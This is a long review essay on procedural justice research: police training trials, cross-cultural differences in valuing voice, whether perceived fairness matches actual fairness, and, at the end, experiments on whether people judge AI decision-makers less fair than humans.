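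Many residents may never have met a trained officer. The survey covered residents of these streets whether or not the police had stopped them, and untrained officers still answered emergency calls there. Trained officers provided only about half of police time on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about 61% in Houston. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that the presence of other officers may explain why legitimacy did not improve.

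The trained officers also made fewer arrests, and an arrest is a very unfavourable outcome for the person arrested. The officers may have made residents feel less harassed by being polite, or by arresting fewer of them. Unlike Thibaut and Walker's experiments, this trial can't separate the effect of fair process from the effect of better outcomes.

The evidence that the training reduced crime is also uncertain. Before the trial, both groups of streets averaged about 3.1 recorded crimes a month. During it, the average was 2.9 where trained officers patrolled and 3.4 on the other streets. Because police officers write these records, officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes. The estimated fall was larger than average in Cambridge, however, where officers in both groups made few arrests, which counts against that explanation. But calls from the public reporting crime did not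 fall significantly, and neither did recorded crime over the six months after the trial. Only 14 officers were trained, so a few unusually good ones could also have affected the results.

### Actors on the streets of Mexico City

A larger trial gives firmer evidence that training can change behaviour. For *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (2025), Canales, Santini and colleagues randomly chose which of Mexico City's police sectors would receive a three-day course, and followed 966 officers from those sectors and 888 from others. Officers could use the first third of the course to talk about their frustrations with the public, because a pilot had shown that they would not otherwise take the rest seriously.

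An average of 80 days after the course, trained officers scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about fair treatment. Officers can learn which answers a trainer wants, so the researchers also tested them on the street. Between three and twelve months after the course, pairs of actors approached 488 officers who did not know they were being tested. In one scene, an actor complained that a stranger was photographing cars and houses. In the other, an actor accused a transgender woman of indecent exposure. Hidden devices recorded the encounters, and observers rated the officers' behaviour.

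Trained officers also behaved more fairly in these encounters, though the change was smaller among those who patrolled more dangerous areas. When managers were trained too, the effect on their officers was larger, which fits what the Scottish officers said about the importance of their own organisation.

Accusing someone in front of an officer, who can't prepare for it, is a demanding test of the officer's neutrality and respect. But the actors followed a script and had nothing at stake. The trial is good evidence of how officers behave, but not of whether people with real complaints, or real reasons to fear arrest, would trust officers more.

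### What the reviews add

Two systematic reviews have pooled police studies of this kind. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, published in 2013, found positive average effects on every outcome it examined, and all of them were statistically significant except the effect on legitimacy. A later review, which *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises, covered 28 studies and found the same pattern:

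| Outcome | Odds ratio | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fair treatment | 1.47 | 14 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 1.62 | 8 |
| Satisfaction and confidence | 1.75 | 29 |
| Legitimacy | 1.58 (not significant) | 7 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If 60% of people are satisfied after an ordinary encounter, an odds ratio of 1.75 means about 72% would be satisfied after one that follows these principles.

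The estimate for legitimacy is about as large as the others but much less certain (p = .148), so the pooled studies provide too little consistent evidence to tell whether fair treatment changes legitimacy. The result for compliance and cooperation is encouraging, but it can include people's accounts of how they behaved during an encounter, as in Queensland, which don't show whether they obey the law for years afterwards.

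Recent work on police violence is no more definite. AIR's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025) examines reforms meant to reduce the use of force and describes the data supporting any specific policy or programme as scant.

### Does fair treatment make people obey the law?

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, who also worked on the hot-spot trial, accepted in reviews published in 2017 and 2020 that people who feel fairly treated tend to regard the police as legitimate, and that people who regard the police as legitimate tend to report obeying the law. But they argued that nobody had shown these links to be causal. For fair treatment to work as a crime policy, a change in how officers behave has to change what people think of the police, and that has to change how often people break the law.

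As with legitimacy, the correlations could have other causes. For example, someone who often breaks the law meets the police in worse circumstances and may be treated more roughly as a result.

The workplace and courtroom experiments that Tyler cited in his 2017 reply make a causal effect more plausible, but accepting a manager's decision is different from giving up speeding. MacCoun's point about the agreement between different methods has a similar limit. Studies using these methods find that fair treatment affects how people judge a decision and the person who made it, but few have measured crime.

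A 1997 study by Raymond Paternoster and colleagues is an exception. It looked at men whom police had arrested for domestic violence, and those who felt that the police had treated them fairly were less likely to offend again. The study is closer to what Nagin and Telep ask for because it measured actual reoffending. But the men were not randomly assigned to fair treatment, and a man who insults the officers arresting him may both get worse treatment and be more likely to offend again.

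The hot-spot trial is better evidence because it randomised the training and recorded less crime. But it supports only part of Tyler's theory. If crime fell because people came to see the police as more legitimate, perceived legitimacy should have risen too, and it didn't. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the theory as a whole, and that researchers should reconsider both the theory and how they measure legitimacy.

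A defender of the theory could answer that the trial was too small to detect the change in legitimacy that the theory predicts. Officers' behaviour improved by 0.39 standard deviations. Suppose that each standard deviation of improvement in behaviour raises residents' perceptions by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of improvement in perceptions raises legitimacy by 0.4. These last two figures are invented but not unreasonably low. The expected effect on legitimacy is then 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.05, while the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect was about 0.2. This answer reconciles the theory with the null result, but it also implies that a five-day course will do very little for legitimacy, at least over nine months.

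People may value fair treatment even if it has only a weak effect on crime, since a driver can appreciate an officer's courtesy and still speed afterward.

### Which links have experimental support?

Tyler's theory and the training programmes together form a causal chain. Training changes how officers behave, their behaviour changes how fair people think they are, perceived fairness increases legitimacy, and legitimacy increases compliance. Randomising the training tests the whole chain at once, but if compliance doesn't change, that result alone can't show which step failed.

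The first link has the strongest field evidence, because independent observers saw fairer behaviour in both the American hot spots and Mexico City. The second link has strong support from laboratory experiments and some from Queensland, where respondents had met the officers. It failed in Scotland, where officers may not have delivered the treatment, and did not appear among hot-spot residents, many of whom may not have met the trained officers.

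Experimental support for the third link is much weaker. The 2025 traffic-stop vignette gave only an uncertain positive result, and neither the Scottish nor the hot-spot trial found a significant effect. None of these trials tests the last link, from legitimacy to obeying the law. A test would have to change how legitimate people think the police are without changing their fear of punishment or the number of arrests, and then track whether they obey the law.

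## Do the findings hold across cultures and for people who distrust the authority?

The field trials described so far took place in Australia, Britain and the United States, except for one in Mexico City, and most of the laboratory experiments used American or European students. The results may not apply in countries where people expect officials to decide without consulting anyone, or where few people trust the police.

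This question involves three separate claims. People everywhere might prefer the same procedures, such as an adversary trial over an inquiry led by a judge. They might judge fairness by the same criteria, such as neutrality and respect. And an unfair procedure might reduce their acceptance of a decision by the same amount. Any one could be true without the others. For example, two drivers from different countries might both want the hearing officer to listen, but only one might want to argue with the warden face to face. They might also agree that a rude officer is unfair but differ in whether they would then refuse to pay.

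### Do people prefer the same procedures?

Thibaut and Walker's group began comparing countries in the 1970s. Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978), in *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, asked 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany to take the role of plaintiff or defendant and rate four procedures. Participants generally preferred the procedures that gave disputants more control, even in France and West Germany, which don't have adversary courts. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain why Americans like adversary trials. However, all four countries are Western, so the study can't show whether the preference holds elsewhere.

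Leung and Lind (1986), in *Procedural Justice and Culture*, compared college students in the United States and Hong Kong. The Americans generally preferred the adversary procedure, while the Hong Kong students were indifferent. The results suggested that the Hong Kong students liked the process control the procedure gave them but disliked the confrontation. If so, the two groups differed more in their attitudes toward confrontation than in how much they valued being heard.

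Later studies also found a stronger preference for conciliation outside the West. According to *And Justice for All* (Lind, Huo and Tyler, 1994), Hong Kong students preferred procedures such as mediation more strongly than Americans did, and Kurdish and Lebanese people living in Germany also favoured conciliatory procedures. But Americans of European descent seem to like negotiation best too, except in legal disputes. Some apparent cultural differences may therefore depend on the kind of dispute researchers describe.

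People who prefer different procedures may still want the same things from them. When Lind reanalysed the European and Hong Kong data, he found that in Hong Kong, as in Europe, preferences depended much more on how fair people thought a procedure was than on whether it favoured their side. Another study, of Hong Kong Chinese and Israeli participants, found that differences in values explained their preferences poorly. Differences in what they believed each procedure would achieve seemed to explain them better. For example, two people may both want to end a quarrel with a neighbour but disagree about whether a hearing would end it or make it worse.

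Cropanzano, Aguinis and colleagues (1999), in *Disputant Reactions to Managerial Conflict Resolution Tactics*, asked 330 students in Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and the United States to imagine a dispute with a coworker and rate five ways a manager could respond. In all four countries, students thought it much fairer for the manager to mediate, by helping the two workers find their own solution, than to ignore the problem. The choice of procedure affected fairness ratings more (.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) than country affected how students rated each procedure (.12). The main exception was the Dominican Republic, where students thought one of the procedures in which the manager decides was fairer than mediation, though only 38 students took part there.

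### Do people use the same criteria?

Lind and colleagues also tested the second claim in their two 1997 studies, which suggested that neutrality, trust and status recognition explain the value of voice. In the first, they checked whether the link between these judgements and perceived fairness differed in strength among American, German and Hong Kong students. Allowing the links to differ by country explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in fairness ratings, which was not a significant improvement.

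The second study found one difference between American and Japanese students. Perceived fairness correlated more strongly with status recognition among the Americans, at .66. The article gives the Japanese correlation as .35 in the text but .48 in a table, so the size of the gap is unclear. Lind and colleagues had predicted a stronger correlation among Americans. They argued that people in egalitarian societies, who move easily between groups, have more reason to wonder whether a group accepts them.

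The students also completed a survey of their values, and the national groups differed on all ten of its scales in the first study and on eight of the ten in the second. These differences count against the objection that university students everywhere share much the same culture.

A more serious problem is how Lind and colleagues measured neutrality. They first asked whether the facts were accurate and whether the procedure brought the issues into the open. Americans and Germans tended to give similar answers to both questions, but students in Hong Kong and Japan did so less consistently, so the researchers dropped the question about openness. They suggested that Hong Kong students, who may prefer indirect ways of handling disputes, see less connection between open discussion and an accurate result. Dropping the question made the remaining comparison cleaner but removed a criterion on which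 the cultures may really differ.

The evidence for shared criteria is strongest when the criteria are broad. MacCoun cites a study in which having a voice and an impartial decision-maker had similar effects in seven countries. But people who agree that an officer should be respectful may disagree about what respect requires. For example, a driver invited to contradict a warden in front of other people could feel respected in some places but embarrassed in others.

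### Does being denied a say matter equally?

The third claim has the most evidence against it. Much of this evidence concerns power distance, a term from Geert Hofstede's 1980 research on cultural values, meaning how far people see inequality between those with more and less formal power as natural or even desirable. People low in power distance expect a superior to consult them and think it proper to disagree with him, while people high in it prefer him to decide and dislike open criticism of him.

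Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, reasoned that people object to being denied a say mainly when they think they should have one. In their first two studies, students imagined working for a company going through major changes. Their new manager either consulted employees repeatedly before deciding or simply announced his decisions. The students then said how committed they would feel to the company.

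| Participants | Commitment without a say | Commitment with a say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: United States (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| First study: China (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| Second study: United States (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Second study: Mexico (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Having a say increased commitment in all three countries, but most in the United States. Americans were about as committed as the others when the manager consulted employees, but much less committed when he did not.

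Part of this gap may come from how students read the story. On a five-point scale of how much the manager tried to involve them, American students rated the manager who consulted nobody at 1.60, and Chinese students rated the same manager at 2.90. The Chinese students were reading in English, their second language, which may have made the difference between the managers less clear to them. Rating habits could also contribute. Cropanzano and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese and Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale and Americans the ends, which would make almost any effect look larger among Americans.

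A third study by Brockner and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking students how much say they had in a real dispute. The correlation between having a say and being satisfied with how the dispute ended was .70 in Germany and .50 in Hong Kong. But the study did not vary voice experimentally, so other differences between the disputes could explain part of the gap.

To test whether power distance explained the national differences, the researchers measured it in each person. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with four statements, such as that people are better off not questioning those in authority. The Chinese students averaged 2.71 out of 5 and the Americans 1.80. But within each country, answers to the four statements were barely consistent with one another. Their reliability was only .26, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and researchers usually want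 at least .7. The second study used a longer questionnaire with a reliability above .7 in both countries.

In all three studies, the effect of voice no longer differed significantly between countries once the researchers accounted for each person's power distance. Power distance still predicted how much voice mattered in the second and third studies. In the first, neither nationality nor power distance predicted this when the researchers analyzed them together, so that study can't show which one explains the difference between countries.

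The fourth study covered 253 employees at a drug manufacturer in Guangzhou. Among employees lower in power distance, those who had more say were more committed to the company (a correlation of .38) and more satisfied with their jobs (.35), and their supervisors rated their work more highly (.21). Among those higher in power distance, none of these correlations was above .08. Because all the employees lived in the same country, differences between Chinese and American rating habits can't explain this result.

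Expectations about having a say can also vary within a country. Brockner and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenberg, Eskew and Miles (1991) in which some students learned that it was normal to have a say in how their work was graded, and others that it was not. Being denied a say reduced perceived fairness more among students who thought having one was normal. This is better evidence that expectations affect people's reactions than any comparison of nations, because the researchers changed what students expected. The result also fits the creativity contests, in which people who learned that they were missing a usual step gave the lowest fairness ratings.

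However, the differences Brockner and colleagues found were small. Across the four studies, differences in the effect of voice by nationality or power distance explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in people's reactions. A manager who knew only that an employee was Chinese could predict little about how much she wanted to be consulted.

### Treatment, results and power distance

Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000), in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, asked whether power distance also affects how much weight people give to parts of fair treatment besides voice, namely neutrality, trustworthiness and respect. Two of their four studies looked at employees who had either had a dispute with their supervisor or taken one to the supervisor. The table gives standardised coefficients for how strongly the favourability of the result and the quality of treatment predicted these employees' willingness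 to accept the supervisor's decision.

| Employees | Power distance | Result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 in Hong Kong and Germany | Low | .23 | .66 |
| 344 in Hong Kong and Germany | High | .44 | .40 |
| 305 in the United States | Low | .22 | .71 |
| 305 in the United States | High | .59 | .31 |

Treatment mattered significantly less to people higher in power distance in all four studies. Outcomes mattered significantly more to them in only two, including the American employee study. Tyler and colleagues use the relational model to explain this pattern. They argue that people low in power distance care more about being treated well because they see authorities as more like themselves and feel a personal bond with them. People high in power distance have a more formal and distant relationship with authorities, so a superior's manner means less to them personally.

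Treatment still mattered to people high in power distance, but less than it did to people low in it. As in the earlier surveys, the direction of causation is uncertain.

MacCoun describes negotiation exercises in China and the United States in which fair process made people care less about a disappointing result when deciding whether to deal with the same partner again. This effect was stronger among the Chinese participants, apparently because they were more likely to describe themselves in terms of their relationships with others. This is compatible with the finding that fair process can matter less in China than in the United States, because power distance concerns superiors and a negotiating partner is an equal. Together, the two findings make it misleading to rank whole countries by how much their people value fair process.

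### When people doubt that the police can do their job

The theory that fair policing leads to legitimacy and cooperation came mostly from research in English-speaking countries. *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* (Tankebe, 2009) tested it with a survey of residents of Accra, the capital. Their willingness to cooperate depended on practical considerations such as how effective they thought the police were.

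The usual measure of legitimacy also failed in Accra. It combines trust in the police with a feeling of obligation to obey them, but the two had no significant relationship there. People can feel obliged to obey the police out of fear, and counting that feeling toward legitimacy would make the police look more legitimate than they are. Researchers can have this problem even with a perfect translation of the questionnaire.

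Effectiveness may also affect trust itself. Tankebe (2008), in *Police Effectiveness and Police Trustworthiness in Ghana*, found that perceived effectiveness was important in whether Ghanaians considered the police trustworthy. A victim has little reason to report a crime to officers who seldom solve crimes, even if they would take her statement politely.

Other results from Ghana are more favourable to Tyler's theory. Tankebe, in *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice*, surveyed 374 Accra residents about vigilante violence. Police trustworthiness was among the strongest predictors of whether they supported it, along with age and education, but police effectiveness was not. People's willingness to help the police may depend on whether they think it will do any good, while their support for vigilante violence may depend more on whether they trust the official system.

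Tankebe, Boakye and Amagnya (2020), in *Traffic violations and cooperative intentions among drivers*, studied commercial drivers in Ghana. Those who thought the police were fair were more likely to say they would cooperate. But perceived fairness was related to how often drivers admitted breaking traffic laws only in combination with experience of police corruption, whether they had encountered it themselves or heard about it from others. Corruption also predicted violations directly. Drivers who have had to bribe officers may conclude that traffic law is negotiable, and an officer's courtesy may not change their minds.

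These results could reflect Ghanaian culture or the way the police behave in Ghana. *Procedural Justice, Obligation to Obey, and Cooperation with Police*, a study of Ghanaian immigrants, helps a little to separate these explanations. Immigrants who thought the police in their new country were fair felt more obliged to obey them and were more willing to cooperate. Their views of the police in Ghana affected neither. How effective they thought the police were did not affect whether they felt obliged to obey, but it was still the strongest influence on cooperation. People who emigrate differ in many ways from those who stay, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

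### People who identify with a smaller group

The relational model implies that fair treatment should matter less to some people. In the model, an officer's respect is evidence of a driver's standing in the group the officer represents. If she doesn't see herself as part of that group, or doesn't care whether it accepts her, this evidence matters little to her, and she should judge the officer mainly by whether he cancels the fine.

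Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) tested this prediction in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, using the same survey that supplied Tyler and colleagues' data on American employees. They measured how strongly people identified with their ethnic group and with American society. MacCoun reports that people were generally more willing to accept a supervisor's decision when the procedures were fair. The exception was the group researchers call separatists, who identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with American society. They gave more weight to results and less to treatment.

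Weak identification with the wider society, rather than strong ethnic identification, seems to make people give less weight to how an authority treats them. Huo et al. (2005) describe two surveys, one of workers and one of people who had dealt with the police and other legal authorities. When the authority came from a different ethnic group, people gave more weight to treatment if they identified strongly with a group they shared with that authority, such as their organisation. How strongly they identified with their own ethnic group made no difference. MacCoun reports that in the second survey, by Huo (2003), Californians who identified strongly with their ethnic group also tended to identify more strongly as Americans. Separatists, who identify strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the wider society, therefore seem fairly rare, which also makes their reactions harder to estimate.

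An instrumental account could explain some of this too. A worker who feels excluded from American society may expect supervisors from other groups to discriminate against her. A polite hearing is then poor evidence that the decision will be fair, so she has reason to wait for the result before judging it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure what outcomes workers expect as well as how much they want to belong.

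People can distrust an authority and still identify with the group it represents, as when a proud citizen thinks the police are biased. MacCoun notes that African Americans are about twice as likely as others to report low confidence in the police, but that alone doesn't show that they care less about fair treatment. In Tyler and Huo's Californian survey, satisfaction with legal authorities was more strongly linked to procedural fairness than to a favourable result, both among young minority men, whom the researchers regarded as a high-risk group (coefficients of .84 and .11), and among everyone else (.77 and .16).

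These figures show how people react once they believe an officer has been fair. Distrust may make it harder for people to believe this, which would fit the "high-high" pattern that Bianchi and colleagues found among people who distrusted an authority.

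## Does feeling fairly treated show that a process was fair?

Nearly all the research described so far measures perceived fairness, or how fair people think a procedure was. A driver who rates her hearing 6 out of 7 is reporting her impression of it. Whether the hearing was fair can depend on things she didn't see, such as whether the officer considered her photographs before ruling, or whether he cancels fines more readily for drivers from richer streets. An authority can therefore raise its ratings by making its procedures fairer or just by making them look fairer.

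### Standards that don't depend on perception

The legal philosopher Solum (2004) proposes two such standards for civil disputes. Under his Accuracy Principle, procedures should make the legally correct result as likely as possible in each case. His Participation Principle gives everyone with an interest in the case a right to take an adequate part in it. A litigant's anger or contentment doesn't show whether a court met these standards.

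Solum doesn't think accuracy can be the only standard. A system that was always right would still be very unfair if it took up everyone's lives and most of society's wealth. Any affordable system will leave some mistakes uncorrected, and people who lose because of them still have to obey. He argues that the law has legitimate authority over people only if they had a meaningful chance to take part.

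### What the cameras recorded

Researchers can compare people's impressions of officers with how the officers behave, though not with what the officers are thinking. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action*, made this comparison in Schenectady, New York. They interviewed people who had dealt with the city's police and obtained patrol-car recordings of 539 of the same encounters. Two observers separately coded each recording for fair behaviour, such as listening patiently, and unfair behaviour, such as disrespect.

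Worden and McLean compared observers' scores of police officers' behaviour with fairness ratings from people the officers had dealt with. Fair behaviour correlated with those ratings at only .14, and unfair behaviour at −.31. Together they explained at most 12% of the variation in ratings. Most of the mismatches favoured the officer. In more than 40% of all encounters, people gave high ratings to behaviour that observers scored as low or moderate, while the opposite mismatch occurred in 7%. When observers saw little fair behaviour, half of the people interviewed rated the officer's fairness very high. Worden and McLean suggest, tentatively, that people who already liked the police gave officers the benefit of the doubt.

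The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because the cameras faced forward from the dashboard and observers often had to rely on sound, without seeing gestures or expressions. Outsiders' judgements can also match those of the people involved more closely than they did here. In a study of legal negotiations summarised in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2016), independent coders identified behaviour that reliably related to the negotiators' own assessments. But Worden and McLean think measurement error can't explain most of the gap. In *Reflections on Police Reform* (2017), they urge researchers to distinguish sharply between fair treatment as people experience it and as officers deliver it.

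Even a perfect recording would leave out something important. An officer can listen patiently on camera after he has already made up his mind.

### Fair treatment as a tool

Ronald Cohen raised this problem in 1985, in an article on companies that invite employees to help make decisions. According to MacCoun, Cohen argued that employers and employees have conflicting interests, so an employer may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Employees who have had a say feel more loyal, and the employer need not give up any control. The finding that people value a say even when it has no influence makes this worry more serious, because employers lose very little by offering it.

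MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's desire for voice and dignity helps a diverse society cooperate when there isn't enough for everyone, but it also makes them easier to exploit for whoever controls the resources and the procedures. He compares this to a practice the sociologist Erving Goffman described in a 1952 essay. After a swindle, con artists "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same.

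One of MacCoun's colleagues watched a judge do something similar. Lawyers in an injury case had agreed on a settlement without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse it because she wanted a hearing. So the judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom, and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement.

The judge may not have wronged her. If she wanted a judge to hear her and the settlement was good, she got what she wanted. But if she agreed because she thought he had weighed her evidence, he got her consent by misleading her, even though she could have been just as satisfied.

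Authorities also have a financial reason to care about how fair they seem. MacCoun describes a 2000 study in which Lind, Greenberg and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How workers felt they were treated during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they took legal action than how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure workers felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. If some of the workers who would then not have sued had good claims, part of that saving would be money their employers owed them.

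### Does the research teach authorities to pacify people?

Some critics fault procedural justice researchers. In "Let Them Eat Due Process" (1991), Craig Haney argued that Americans' preoccupation with proper procedure distracts them from large and lasting inequalities. Dennis Fox added in 1993 that psychologists who study procedures dismiss outcomes too easily and assume without argument that legal authorities should have more legitimacy.

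Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, gives an example from Chicago. Garry McCarthy, who became head of the city's police in 2011, summarised procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". He wanted officers to explain each street stop respectfully, which he called "selling" it to the pedestrian. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that nearly half of the records did not state the reasonable suspicion that the law requires for such stops. Officers may have had reasons they did not record, but the department could not show that they did.

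A pedestrian seldom knows whether an officer had a lawful reason to stop him. If fairness heuristic theory is right, he may take the officer's courtesy as a sign that the stop was lawful. Thacher objects that a police chief who presses for more stops while training officers in courtesy exploits this inference. He contrasts Chicago under McCarthy with Milwaukee, where the police also made many more stops but told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and to avoid intrusive searches. Milwaukee's policy reduced the burden on the people they stopped, while Chicago's mainly changed how officers imposed it.

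MacCoun defends his colleagues against part of this charge. Procedural justice researchers have often warned about manipulation, and in 1986 Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published an article on how people learn to care about opportunities to speak instead of actual control over decisions. Tyler has also said that his research takes no position on whether people ought to be satisfied with legal authorities. Although a psychologist can reasonably stay neutral on this question, a police chief who acts on the research has to take a position.

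Some of the measures also depend on contested value judgments. Thacher notes that an influential study by Sunshine and Tyler measured the benefits of legitimacy partly by asking whether the police should be able to search homes for stolen property without a judge's permission. A reader who thinks judges should approve such searches could regard some of those benefits as harms.

### Can people spot a sham?

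Defenders of the research can point to the frustration effect, which suggests that an authority risks a backlash if it keeps inviting people to speak and then ignores them. Thacher thinks whole institutions could face a similar backlash. Once people realise that an agency designs its procedures to look fair, its comment cards and ready-made explanations may seem cynical.

However, people can notice a pattern only if they see several decisions or other people's cases, and many drivers will contest only one fine. Lind, Kanfer and Earley also warned that their results may understate the danger. Their students valued having a say even after the experimenter admitted that it could change nothing, so an authority that hides this fact should find it even easier to seem fair.

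The Schenectady recordings give mixed support to the defence. Most people's ratings hardly depended on how officers behaved, but arrested people's ratings depended on it more. Between 23% and 58% of arrested people rated the officer's fairness very high, depending on what the observers saw. Arrested people may judge more carefully because they have more to lose, or they may start with less goodwill towards the police.

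### Is respect owed anyway?

Another reply is that officials should treat people with respect whether or not it makes them more cooperative. In *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021) describe a "dignitarian" view held by the philosophers Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron. On this view, a hearing respects the defendant as someone who can reason and explain himself, so denying him one is unjust even if his guilt is certain. An English judge made a similar point in 1723, remarking that even God asked Adam what he could say in his defence before condemning him. Since God already knew what Adam had done, the hearing must have had some purpose other than gathering evidence.

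Meyerson and colleagues contrast this view with Ronald Dworkin's. He held that a bad procedure does people no moral harm apart from the harm of a mistaken decision. On his account, nobody would owe a hearing to a defendant whose guilt was already certain.

If the dignitarians are right, respect is more than a way to keep people quiet, and sham hearings are worse than the critics say. An officer who nods at a driver's photographs and then ignores them has not treated her as someone whose reasons count, even if she leaves satisfied. A respectful manner also cannot justify a stop that the police should not have made. Thacher cites the legal scholar Eric Miller's observation that interrogators have long used empathy and respect to get suspects to cooperate, even though cooperating may be against the suspects' interests.

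### Do fair procedures reduce mistakes?

Feeling fairly treated would be more informative if procedures that seem fair usually produced better decisions. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* describes an argument that people use the fairness of court procedures to estimate whether the courts have found the truth and punished justly. Some of Leventhal's rules make this a sensible inference, because an officer who gathers good information should make fewer mistakes, and an appeal gives someone the chance to correct the rest.

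Other features that people like have no such benefit. Courtesy alone doesn't make a ruling more accurate, and the adversary trial may distort the evidence. MacCoun cites a 1980 study by Sheppard and Vidmar in which adversarial questioning, compared with inquisitorial questioning, biased witnesses' answers towards the side that called them. People can also dislike features that might help. In the negotiation study, appeals to supposedly neutral standards such as legal authority made the process seem less fair.

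A reliable sign of fairness can stop being reliable once authorities learn to produce it. To a driver, an officer's courtesy is evidence of honesty only if honest officers are more courteous than dishonest ones. If the city trains all its officers to be equally courteous, the driver can no longer use courtesy to tell which of them are honest.

### Two agencies with the same score

Imagine two cities that each handle 1,000 appeals against parking fines. In each city, half of the drivers have evidence that should get their fines cancelled. Polite staff in both cities accept drivers' photographs, thank them and promise a ruling within a week. One city reads the submissions, while the other throws them away and cancels 40% of fines at random.

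| | Agency that reads submissions | Agency that discards them |
|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Fines cancelled: 500 drivers with good evidence | 350 | 200 |
| Fines cancelled: 500 drivers without it | 50 | 200 |
| Total fines cancelled | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 500 |

The second agency is wrong half the time, but its average rating is the same as the first's. Asking whether staff listened would not help, because they seemed to listen in both cities. It would be better to ask drivers what evidence they sent and whether they won. Drivers with good evidence won 70% of the time in the first city and 40% in the second, while those without it won 10% and 40%. In practice the contrast would be less clear, because many drivers overestimate how strong their evidence is.

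Researchers could also use the survey to ask drivers whether the ruling mentioned anything specific from their submission. This would expose the second agency, but only until the agency started adding a sentence about each photograph. Drivers who appeal several times might also become suspicious, so if enough people do, researchers could check whether ratings fall with repeated appeals.

Better evidence would have to come from the decisions themselves. Independent reviewers could decide a random sample of cases a second time without knowing the original rulings. Researchers could also submit pairs of test appeals that differ only in whether they include a decisive photograph. If the photograph never affects the ruling, the agency probably isn't considering it. These tests follow MacCoun's suggestion that researchers compare the signs of fairness people see with how authorities reach their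 decisions.

Suppose a third agency also discards drivers' submissions, but checks footage from street cameras and gets 95% of its rulings right. The reviewers would rank it first, even though the paired appeals would show that nothing drivers send affects its rulings. Whether its procedure is fair depends on whether it owes drivers only a correct ruling or also consideration of what they say, and no further measurement of the agency can settle that question.

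### From what people respond to to what is valuable

Thacher writes that procedural justice research shows what people respond to, "not necessarily what they truly value". Even if experiments proved that a hearing raises drivers' ratings, concluding that hearings are valuable would require a further premise.

If it is good for people to feel content, then hearings are valuable, but so are the second agency's false hearings, as long as drivers never find out.

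Another view is that something is valuable if people would want it when they understood it. To find out whether a hearing meets this standard, researchers would have to tell drivers what happens to their submissions and then ask whether they still want the hearing. The schedules experiment comes close, but having a say made students feel more in control even when they knew that the goal was fixed.

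It can also be hard to decide which of a person's preferences to count. People sometimes care more about how they were treated after going through a procedure than they did when choosing it. Tyler, Huo and Lind think experience has taught them what matters to them. MacCoun suspects that they may also be coming to accept a result they can no longer change. He adds that many psychologists consider such adjustment healthy, so it need not be a sign of confusion. But even when it is wise to accept a loss, the authority may have been wrong to impose it.

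A third premise is that people have a right to a hearing, as Duff, Waldron and Solum believe. The value of a hearing then doesn't depend on how people respond to it, and a driver who wouldn't have minded going without one is still entitled to it. Officials can still use psychological findings to learn which behaviour people experience as respectful or insulting. Meyerson and colleagues also consider the findings significant but argue that moral theory has to explain why procedures matter.

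These premises lead to different conclusions about the agency that discards submissions. Someone who cares only about contentment could let it continue. Someone who cares about informed preferences would tell drivers what happens to their photographs and ask them again. Someone who believes that drivers have a right to a hearing would require the agency to read what they send.

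## Is an AI decision-maker judged less fair than a human one?

Suppose the city replaces its hearing officer with an AI system that examines the same photographs and upholds the same fine. A driver who finds this less fair can't be reacting to the result, which hasn't changed. She may expect the system to make more mistakes, or object to being judged by a machine, however accurate it is. Researchers study such reactions by describing the same decision to all participants, but telling some that a human made it and others that an AI did.

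### Human and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments of this kind with American participants. In the first, 1,710 people read about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version of the story. He failed to get a $2,500 refund for a camera, failed to get bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied three features of the procedure:

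- Either a human or an algorithm decided. The story described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace or was too complex to describe simply.

The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. In both, participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

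| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can retrace | +0.305 | +0.295 |

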